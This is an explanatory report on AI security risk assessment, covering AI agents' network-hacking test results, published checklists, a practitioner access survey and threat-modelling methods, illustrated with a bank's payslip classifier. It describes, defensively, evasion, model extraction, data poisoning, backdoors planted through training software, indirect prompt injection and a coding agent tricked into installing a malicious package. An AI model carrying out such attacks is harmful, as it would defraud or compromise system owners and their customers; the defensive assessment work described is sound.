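The points for expertise rest on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce. AI agents have begun to undermine that assumption, as Sperisen and colleagues found for novices earlier in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test from December, using a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026),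 security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. According to the AI Security Institute, the best model as of April had finished its earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

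The test favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9 therefore cautions that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which gives results on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

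Even so, the results are a good reason to rate some attacks again. In the points table, stealing the bank's model scored 27, or very low feasibility. If an agent let a layman do the work of an expert, the total would fall to 21, or low feasibility. If the agent also finished within a day instead of a month, the total would be 17, or medium feasibility. Those 17 points are for confidential knowledge and a difficult opportunity. An agent that worked out the bank's internal layout would remove the 7 points for knowledge, leaving 10, or high feasibility. The bank can still keep the opportunity difficult, for example by isolating the server that holds the model.

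How much this matters to the bank depends on its other conditions. If M rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the feasibility of evasion, treating the routes as independent, would rise only from 0.81 to 0.86, and the easiest route would still be graded 0.6. But if the classifier checked a form that only the bank issues and a strict cap closed the query route, stealing the model would be the only way left, and the same rise in M would make evasion six times as feasible. Owners who have relied on attackers' lack of skill therefore have the most to review.

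Zero Energy tested how well a model can break into a network, not how well it can craft adversarial examples or poison data. It supports higher grades for stealing models and altering stored training data, but is much weaker evidence about surrogates and queries. An agent that can write and run code could still probably help an amateur with both. If agents gave unskilled fraudsters the same chances as skilled ones, the overall figure in the two-group example would rise from 0.71 to 0.98.

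Safeguards on commercial models may keep many amateurs from using them for this purpose, but perhaps not for long. An AI Security Institute analysis, covered in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, found that models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks. The safeguards on downloadable models are also easy to bypass. The institute warns that this gap doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the larger jumps that closed models have made since.

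Any grade for expertise therefore needs a date. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security) reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. The institute measures length by how long a task takes a human expert. At that rate it would grow nearly sixfold in a year, and newer models have already beaten the projection. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now. An owner with graded attack trees can start most quickly by finding every condition graded low because it needed an expert, and rating it again on the assumption that an AI agent can supply the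 expertise cheaply.

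## How are these checklists used, and do their answers match real systems?

Yes-or-no trees and graded scores both depend on answers from people who are busy building a product. Besides research methods such as ASRA-Q and FRAME, a company can use a ready-made tool from Google, RAND, the American cable and internet company Comcast, or MITRE. These tools differ in their questions and in who answers them, and they can produce different results for the same system.

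### Four published tools

Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), has 13 questions for security practitioners whose organisations use generative AI. The results divide 15 risks into those relevant to the organisation and those it has already mitigated, and suggest controls (protective measures) for them. Google's *SAIF Risk Assessment* calls the result an "instant and tailored checklist", but the tool's page recommends using it only to start conversations and guide further research.

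RAND published its tool in February 2026. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a companion to a guide for developers, security experts and policy professionals. Users answer questions about their system and get advice on which controls to adopt.

The guide also ranks controls for each phase of a system's life. According to RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, the ranking uses a weighted sum of threats from two published lists. A simple sum of this kind gives each control the score

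S = w₁ + w₂ + …

where each w is the weight of a threat that the control reduces. Suppose one control reduces three threats with weights 3, 2 and 2, and another reduces a single threat with weight 5. The first scores 7 and ranks higher. But if the conditions for its first two threats are false on a particular system, it is worth only 2 there and should rank lower. RAND calls its order a starting point because organisations differ in the threats they face and the controls they already have.

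Comcast's *Project GuardRail* is a questionnaire for an application's developers. Every AI application must meet 28 baseline requirements. One that keeps learning must meet 6 more, and one that trains on user data or interacts with users must meet another 19. Four more questions cover generative AI. A threat modelling team then reviews the developers' answers.

MITRE's framework, *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), is for US government agencies and others that follow NIST's rules for securing information systems. It identifies 100 controls in NIST's catalogue that AI may affect. For these, it gives assessors questions to ask a system's owners in interviews, with sample answers that have blanks for the details.

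| Tool | Who answers | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Security practitioners | Relevant and mitigated risks, with suggested controls |
| Hodgson and colleagues | Developers, security experts, policy professionals | Advice on which controls to adopt |
| Comcast | Developers | Answers for a threat modelling team to review |
| Kressel and colleagues | System owners, in an interview | Findings for a formal security assessment |

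### Asking about controls or asking about access

Three of Google's 13 questions ask for facts about the system: how the organisation uses generative AI, whether sensitive user data went into its models, and whether it has agents that take actions. The other ten ask about controls. One of these begins, "Do you perform adversarial testing and training on models". It is the only question Google lists under evasion, so a "yes" is apparently enough to count evasion as mitigated.

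In an assessment by conditions, the assessor would instead ask who can submit an input. The table uses invented answers to compare the two approaches for the bank's payslip classifier and for a classifier that inspects parts inside a locked factory.

| | Bank | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Do the developers do adversarial testing and training? | Yes | No |
| Can an outsider submit an input? | Yes | No |
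| Verdict from the control question | Evasion mitigated | Evasion still a relevant risk |
| Verdict from the conditions | Evasion possible | Evasion impossible for outsiders |

The verdicts differ because adversarial training affects how often an attempt works, while access determines whether anyone can make one. Suppose training cuts the share of altered payslips that fool the bank's classifier from 80% to 20%. A fraudster who could make ten independent attempts would still have an 89% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The factory faces less risk even though it has done nothing to its model, but that could change if someone connects the classifier to a customer's camera.

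It therefore makes sense to ask first what access an attacker has, which determines the possible attacks, and then what controls exist against those attacks. An owner who asks only about controls may spend money protecting the factory's model while the bank's model appears to need no more protection.

Some control questions also leave out how effective the control must be. Google asks whether the organisation protects its models against large-scale malicious queries. The bank could truthfully answer "yes" because it caps uploads. But an assessor needs to know how many documents one person could submit using several accounts, and whether that would be enough for an attack.

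Kressel and colleagues come closer to asking about conditions. They ask, "Which parts of the AI are accessible without user authentication?" The answer is a list, so a reassuring reply is harder to give without checking. Elsewhere, they ask how the owner restricts outside access to the models, and their suggested answer refers to restrictions that make such access impossible. This wording could mislead the developers of a phone app, since anyone who installs the app may be able to extract its model.

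Comcast uses facts about the system to decide which requirements apply. The bank's classifier was trained on customers' payslips and checks applicants' documents, so it would have to meet 47 requirements (28 + 19). If the bank began retraining it continuously on uploads, it would have to meet 53. But the rule could miss an agent that summarises suppliers' websites overnight. If the agent neither interacts with users nor trains on their data, the 19 additional requirements don't apply, even though strangers write the text it reads.

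### Why NCSC's principles are not a checklist

The introduction to *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that the principles "do not provide a checklist" and are not a framework for grading a system. The original version, *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), says the same and describes the principles as context and structure for making decisions about a particular system.

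Several passages in the NCSC principles help explain this choice. NCSC drew up the principles by looking for ways to attack a generic machine learning workflow, so not all of them apply to every organisation. Many published defences are imperfect or untested outside research, according to NCSC, so ticking a box for having one would prove little. Attack techniques also keep changing. In the 2022 version, NCSC asks organisations to judge the risk and consequences for their own application, choose proportionate defences, and give the work to suitably qualified and experienced staff.

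This approach avoids giving a false sense of completeness, but it is hard for a small team to apply without a security specialist. An outside specialist told Tech Monitor that the principles were a positive step but "vague" on the details. For instance, the NCSC tells designers to consider user access, and says that a web-hosted system with public source code may need more defences than a closed system behind a controlled interface. A developer still has to work out who the users are, what access they have and which defences the system needs. Questions about conditions can help, provided someone qualified also considers what they leave out.

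### What 271 practitioners said about access

Grosse and colleagues measured how much access varies between systems. Their anonymous 43-question survey ran from April to July 2023. They used personal contacts, social media and online communities to recruit people who worked with AI in industry. Of the 271 who took part, 201 answered every question. The table shows what people outside the company could access.

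| Accessible to outsiders | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Inputs only | 7.4% |
| Inputs, outputs and training data | 2.6% |
| Inputs, outputs and the model's parameters | 1.8% |
| All four | 1.8% |
| Rarer combinations | About 3% |
| At least one of the four questions unanswered | 25.1% |

Here, access to inputs means the ability to query the model. Among the 203 people who answered all four questions, 44% gave outsiders access to inputs and outputs only, a third gave no access and 10% allowed inputs only. Those percentages would be misleading if the people who skipped a question had unusually open or closed systems.

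The inputs-only group is still exposed to evasion attacks prepared on a surrogate model. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on how well such attacks transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor its exact training data. They also found that in about 10% of cases, outsiders could see outputs but not choose the inputs. Few researchers have studied whether someone could copy a model just by observing its outputs for other people's inputs.

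### How the answers compare with research

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could send over the whole time the model was available. They compared the answers with the number of queries that published attacks needed, using surveys of 11 papers on black-box evasion and 40 on model extraction.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Extraction papers that need this many |
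|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most systems that outsiders could query allowed either very few queries or unlimited queries, while researchers concentrated on the numbers in between. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers assume too much, and recommend work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

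The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, roughly two thirds of those who allowed any. Grosse and colleagues likewise estimate that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could apply to between 28.8% and 44.4% of the systems in their sample.

The gap looked wider for poisoning. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed the attacker could change 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed 10% to 30%. Yet only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could access their training data. To plant a backdoor and then trigger it, an attacker would need access to both the training data and the model's inputs, and 4.7% said outsiders could access both.

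The survey's question about what share of the data came from public sources is now less useful for this comparison, because Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The survey also found that 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor.

### How far the survey applies today

The survey answers are more than three years old, and the survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. None of its four access questions covered who can write the text that a model reads, so the results can't show how many of today's agents are open to indirect prompt injection.

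About 77% of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe, and the survey reached only English speakers. 51.7% of respondents had models in production. Many of the others were still preparing a model for release or deciding what to use AI for, so the access they described may have changed later. Respondents with several projects chose one to describe, such as their favourite, and it may not have been the one most exposed to outsiders.

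For a random sample of this size, the usual 95% margin of error on the 32.8% figure would be

1.96 × √(0.328 × 0.672 / 271) ≈ 0.056

or between about 27% and 38%. But the researchers didn't draw a random sample, so the true share could lie outside that range. The survey is good evidence that access differs greatly between systems. It is a poor basis for guessing whether outsiders can query a particular one, which its developers can usually find out in an afternoon.

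### How wording changes an answer

The survey also shows how hard it is to write questions that everyone understands the same way. Grosse and colleagues tested theirs on ten people from industry and reworded three that caused trouble, but the printed questionnaire still has a question about access to "test data". The researchers meant inputs to the finished model, but many developers use the term for examples they hold back to check a model's accuracy. Some respondents may have answered about those examples instead.

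"Third party" is also ambiguous. The researchers counted clients, like employees, as people inside the company's access controls. A service that any paying customer can query could therefore look closed to third parties, although the companies accused of distilling Claude used customer accounts. An assessor should ask separately about each group concerned, such as applicants, paying customers, suppliers and the public.

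In the printed questionnaire, the lowest option for queries is "fewer than 10", with no separate option for zero, so the 36.5% of systems that appear to allow no queries may include some that allow a few. A few queries make little difference to model extraction, but one is enough for a fraudster to submit a payslip prepared on a surrogate model.

Several questions failed because they asked respondents to give an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how easily they could judge the quality of their training data. The answers centered on 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, and Grosse and colleagues concluded that they contained too little information to use. Any checklist that asks whether controls are "robust" risks the same problem, because two developers could honestly disagree about whether that word describes the same system. They should be able to agree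 on a factual question, such as whether the upload page has a limit.

Developers' knowledge of the attacks matters too. NCSC cites studies showing that many machine learning practitioners don't know the specific weaknesses of their algorithms, or lack the tools to assess them. Grosse and colleagues mention earlier work that found practitioners had low to medium concern about AI security, and a 2023 interview study by Mink and colleagues on why companies deploy so few defences. The title of that study begins, "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". Someone who feels that way may not know whether the company's adversarial testing is adequate, but can probably say who receives the model's output.

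Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had to their systems. They tested 56 pairs of factors and set a strict threshold to avoid chance findings, so they could have missed a weak link. They suggest that the business model, application or industry may matter more. A reviewer therefore shouldn't skip the access questions just because a team knows a lot about security.

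### Would two assessors give the same answers?

In the trial of Yajima and colleagues' damage assessment, several assessors reached almost the same results. That is encouraging, but they were assessing the harm an attack would do, not whether the conditions for the attack hold. The ASRA-Q trial with developers was not designed to measure agreement on those conditions.

A company can test this itself by having two people answer the same questions separately. It shouldn't rely on the percentage of matching answers, because two people who both say "yes" to nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

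κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers that match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance, given how often each person says "yes".

Suppose two assessors at the bank each answer 100 questions about conditions. Both say "yes" to 85 and "no" to 5, and they disagree on the remaining 10, with each saying "no" to half of those. They agree on 90% of the questions. But each said "yes" 90 times, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and

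κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

which is only moderate. Each assessor ruled out ten conditions, and the other confirmed just five of them. Since a "no" can make an attack appear impossible, this disagreement is more worrying than the 90% suggests. The bank should look at the ten disputed questions one by one. Some will need better wording, and others will turn out to depend on a fact that only one assessor knew.

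### Who should check the answers

Developers usually know their system best, but they have deadlines, and confirming that a condition for an attack is met gives them more work. Both Comcast and Kressel et al. bring in someone else, either a threat modelling team or an assessor who interviews the owner. An interview takes longer than a form, but the assessor can ask how the owner knows that an answer is correct.

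The reviewer should also ask for evidence. *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, places companies in one of five stages of maturity. Users must cap their score at the second stage for any ability they can describe but can't back up with a document, policy or measurement. The same rule would work for conditions, with a "no" changed to "unknown" if there is no evidence for it.

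If time is short, the reviewer should start with the "no" answers that decide a verdict. Take the version of the example in which the bank's classifier checks a form that only the bank issues. Blocking evasion then depended on three answers being "no": that outsiders have no copy of the model, can't send many queries and can't get similar data. If each "no" has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

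1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

and one is enough to reopen the attack. Checking a few "yes" answers would do nothing to reduce that figure. The reviewer could instead open several test accounts and try to exceed the upload cap, and ask the staff who run the bank's file storage to list everyone who can download the model.

### When to fill in the checklist again

Comcast says its questionnaire can be used at any phase of development, and RAND divides a system's life into design, development, deployment and operation. Of the 15 families of controls in RAND's guide, 11 appear in all four phases because each phase calls for different safeguards. Answers to questions about attackers also change over time.

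| When | A question worth asking | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Does the user need to see a score? | Product designers |
| Procurement | Who else has this model, and what data went into it? | The supplier |
| Just before release | Do the planned limits work on the live system? | The people who run it |
| Change of access | Who can now send inputs, see outputs or write text that the model reads? | Whoever makes the change |
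| New model version | Have the data sources or the base model changed? | The developers |

Removing a condition may take almost no work during design. If the bank decides then not to show applicants a score, it won't have to take the feature away from them later. NCSC suggests that teams working in short cycles called sprints include a security review in each one. It also recommends starting with a rough threat model and refining it during development.

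Checklists are harder to use in procurement because the buyer can't answer many of the questions. Comcast intends its questionnaire for outside suppliers as well as a company's own developers. Kressel and colleagues note that a company using someone else's AI service usually shares responsibility for the controls with the supplier, and has to establish who is responsible for which parts. "The supplier handles that" should count as "unknown" until the supplier has confirmed it in writing. It is best to ask before signing the contract, while the buyer can still choose another supplier.

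Just before release, someone should answer the access questions again from the live settings instead of the design. Kressel and colleagues also have assessors recheck any control the owner repaired after a first assessment, since a repair can fail or open another route for an attacker.

A condition can become true after release without any change to the model. Suppose the bank's marketing department announces that the payslip classifier is built on a particular public image model. NCSC warns that this kind of information helps attackers prepare an attack on a surrogate with the same parent model. The announcement would therefore make condition B, having the public base model, easier to exploit. The marketing department is unlikely to know about the checklist, so someone who does should review what it plans to publish.

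Checklists are hardest to use for systems that keep learning. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the security of these systems needs reassessment whenever a new version of the model appears, which could be several times a day. People won't fill in a form that often, so the owner could have a program check the facts that a computer can read, such as the upload cap, the list of data sources and who has permission to download the model. A person would then need to answer again only when one of those facts changed, or when researchers published an attack that depended on something the form didn't cover.

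## What does an assessment by conditions miss that other methods catch?

An assessment by conditions covers only the attacks that a specialist has turned into trees, even if every answer on the checklist is correct. Methods that start from something else reveal different problems.

| Starting point | First question |
|---|---|
| Conditions | What does each known attack need, and does an attacker have it? |
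| Components | What could go wrong in each part of the system? |
| Assets | What could an attacker read, change or block? |
| Harms | What damage could the system suffer, and which attacks cause it? |
| Attackers' steps | How have attacks on other systems unfolded? |

### Components, and failures without an attacker

In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) divide a generic system into nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs. They list 78 risks, including some that appear only in the system as a whole. Developers match their own system to the nine components and work through the list.

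Many of the 78 risks need no attacker. A translation system that learns from the web may train on its own published translations, as Google Translate is rumoured to have done in its early days. A classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves turned out to be detecting snow. Staff may start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. An attack tree leaves out all of these risks because its top event is always an attack.

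It is sensible to leave such failures to quality control rather than a security assessment, but the two can't be fully separated. As McGraw and colleagues point out, attackers can exploit flaws that engineers introduced by accident, and people who trust a model too much are less likely to notice an attack on it. A security assessor should therefore at least read the results of the quality tests.

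The list is harder to use than a set of yes-or-no questions. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* criticises it for mixing attacks, failures and consequences, and for overlapping entries, such as those on data confidentiality and data storage. It describes the work as more an analysis than a tool, though somebody could build a tool from it. According to Dark Reading, the software company IriusRisk has since based a threat modelling library on the list. In January 2024, BIML published a version for large language models.

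### Assets, and ordinary break-ins

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) presents a method developed at Intel with AI agents in mind. It covers eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (settings that developers choose), test criteria, and test results. For each asset, the assessor records what an attacker could do on a scale of nine capabilities: four degrees of reading, four degrees of writing, and blocking access. One degree of writing, "contribute", means adding data without being able to read the rest, which is enough for prompt injection and some poisoning.

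For each stage of development and operation, the assessor notes which capability each weakness would give an attacker. For components from outside, such as a pre-trained model, the assessor records an assumption and a reason for it, such as the supplier's reputation. A program then compares this record with a knowledge base that lists the minimum capabilities each attack needs. A backdoor attack, for instance, needs the "contribute" capability over the training data and the ability to make limited changes to an input.

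The final comparison is much like computing an attack tree, but the assessor builds the record from the system's own weaknesses, including ordinary ones, before considering any attack on AI. A hardware specialist who knows nothing about adversarial examples can report that a fault would let an intruder briefly change the model's parameters, and the program can match this to evasion. In an assessment by conditions, the developers might never hear about the fault.

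Break-ins are especially dangerous because a single one can make several conditions true. Suppose the bank's upload page caps submissions and hides the classifier's scores. An intruder on the server behind the page could bypass the cap and read the scores, and would then have everything needed for model extraction. If the chance of such a break-in is 5%, the chance that the intruder gets both uncapped submissions and the scores is also 5%. An assessor who treated them as two independent 5% chances would multiply them and get 0.25%.

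As with theft of the model, the specialist can add a branch for intrusion under each condition, and should mark which conditions depend on the same server or password.

Agents tie machine learning security more closely to ordinary software security. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a coding agent at a company that keeps some software packages private. An attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as a private one, then prompts the agent to use that package. If the agent doesn't specify the private source, the build tool may download the attacker's version and run it. An assessor who considered who can write text that the model reads would find the prompting step, but could easily miss how the build tool chooses packages.

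Worked examples don't show how many threats a method overlooks. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), which presents an earlier tool from the University of Zürich, describes a better test, in which participants used the tool to recreate a threat model that cybersecurity experts had made of a healthcare platform. The paper reports that the tool was effective in helping participants identify threats.

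### Harms, and damage nobody asked about

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide lets an owner start from the damage an attack could do. In the English version, Kiribuchi and colleagues link 11 types of attack to 11 impacts and provide a table for looking up attacks by impact. An owner worried about a malfunctioning model finds data poisoning, evasion and Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory, which can change the model's parameters. The guide also lists what the attacker needs for each attack, so the owner can then check whether an attacker could meet those conditions.

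The lookup table is incomplete. For leakage of training data, it lists only attacks that gather information from the model. The paper's more detailed table also links this leakage to data poisoning, model poisoning and malicious fine-tuning, so it is the better table for an owner to use.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) reviewed papers from four major security conferences held in 2025 and added 64 of them to the second edition of its guide, *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響*, published in April. The guide now lists 12 types of attack and 15 impacts. The new type is knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the documents a system searches. The four new impacts are leaked outputs, abandoned tasks, unexpected refusals and failure to forget. In the last of these, poisoned training data stops a model from properly deleting what it learned from certain records.

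Two of these could matter to the bank. A customer may demand that the bank remove a payslip from the classifier's training data, and a letter from an applicant could make the loan officers' assistant refuse to answer. The earlier trees for the assistant covered theft, harmful actions and false answers, but not refusal.

The guide assumes that ordinary security is already in place and leaves out attacks such as stealing a model through a flaw in network equipment. An owner who looks up "model leakage" therefore finds extraction through queries and side channels, but not plain theft. McGraw and colleagues also mostly leave out attacks on infrastructure, which only the asset-centred method covers systematically.

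### ATLAS, and attacks nobody has published

MITRE ATLAS sorts what attackers do into tactics, which are the goals of each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Most of the tactics come from conventional security, but CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes two that are specific to AI: getting access to a model, and preparing the attack, for example by training a surrogate model offline. An assessor can use the tactics to follow an attack from reconnaissance to final damage and check that the tree hasn't left out a step.

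MITRE (2026) used the catalogue to map incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on. Blocking a chokepoint would block every route on the map, just as removing condition I, the ability to submit a document, would block every route in the bank's evasion tree. But the map contains only the routes investigators know about.

Some techniques in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue do not come from real attacks. The catalogue grades techniques by the evidence for their use, and "feasible" means a technique has worked in research. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter that lets users separate emerging techniques from mature ones. In 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues compared the catalogue with their own list and found that it had no entry for five kinds of attack, including Rowhammer and inferring a person's attributes.

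A catalogue or tree built from published attacks can't include an attack that nobody has published. One newly found route can overturn a verdict of "impossible", as the bank's missing similar-data route showed, so reassuring verdicts become less reliable with age. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that researchers often publish a variant as a new attack because it needs weaker capabilities than earlier ones.

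The best reply is to ask about access instead of named attacks. The bank could ask who can see anything that depends on the classifier's decisions, not just whether outsiders can collect enough decisions to copy the classifier. The answer would still be useful when someone discovered a new attack. Likewise, when indirect prompt injection became known, an owner who had already listed everyone able to write text that a model reads would only have needed to add a tree.

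An assessment by conditions doesn't reach a verdict on access that no known attack uses, and blocking every kind of access would make the product unusable. People also tend to ask only about the kinds of access they already know. The second edition of the Japanese guide includes attacks that recover a language model's inputs through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Few assessors would have asked who shared a cache with their model before researchers showed that it mattered.

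Organisations should therefore have some protection that works however an attack is carried out. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) argues that they can limit the impact of unexpected attacks in ways other than making the model more robust. The bank's plan to confirm salaries with employers is one such measure, since it works even against a method nobody has described.

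A change at a supplier can also make a correct "no" wrong. Suppose the bank gets sample payslips for training from a payroll company, which then starts accepting documents from the public. Strangers can now influence the training data, although nothing has changed at the bank. Regular reassessment would eventually catch this, but the bank would learn sooner if it recorded the fact behind each "no" and required the supplier to report any change to that fact.

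### Two methods applied to the bank's classifier

An analysis of components would lead the bank to consider false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payslips are forged, and the classifier flags 90 of those along with 495 genuine ones. About 85% of the flags are wrong, so busy staff might start approving half of the flagged payslips without looking. The bank would then catch 45 forgeries instead of 90, and a forger's chance of success would rise from 10% to 55% without anyone attacking the model. The asset-centred method would miss this because it covers only what an attacker could do.

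That method would instead lead the bank to examine its training software. Developers often rotate or blur training images just before using them, so that a classifier learns to cope with poor scans. During this step, a malicious version of the software could add a small mark to some payslips labelled "genuine". A fraudster could then trigger this backdoor by putting the same mark on a forged payslip. Checking the stored images against their hashes would not detect the marks, because the software never changes the stored copies. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that keeping the altered images for review would take an enormous amount of storage.

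The component list covers poisoned data and backdoored pre-trained models, but an assessor who focused on these could overlook the software that handles the data. An assessment by conditions would also miss the false alarms. It would find the malicious software only if the specialist had included that attack route, which AIST's catalogue mentions.

### Combining the methods

Doing every analysis in full would be too much work for most teams. They could reduce the work by using harms to set priorities, conditions to screen the attacks that could cause those harms, and testing to check the attacks that remain. The table shows how this could work for the bank, with the most serious harm first.

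| Harm | Attacks to consider | Result of checking conditions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier accepts forged payslips | Evasion, poisoning, Rowhammer | Evasion is possible. Poisoning depends on suppliers and training software. Rowhammer is ruled out if no outsider can reach the server's memory | Submit forgeries prepared on a surrogate |
| Customers' payslips leak | Membership inference and other information gathering, poisoning, malicious fine-tuning | Membership inference is possible for someone who already has a payslip. Fine-tuning is ruled out if only staff can retrain the model | Compare results on payslips inside and outside the training set |
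| The classifier becomes slow | Sponge attacks | Possible, because any applicant can upload a document | Upload unusually demanding files |

By starting with harms, the bank avoids spending its first week on an attack that would only slow the classifier down. By checking conditions next, it avoids testing attacks that nobody could carry out. Testing then measures things the trees cannot, such as how often a forgery that fools a surrogate also fools the real classifier. The bank's assistant needs separate tests, and Cunningham and Dotter report that their project has drawn up scenarios for imitating prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

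A wrong "no" at the second step removes an attack from testing altogether, which is the main danger of this order. The bank should therefore reserve some of the testers' time for attacks it has ruled out, and let them try to make the missing condition true by any route, including an ordinary break-in.
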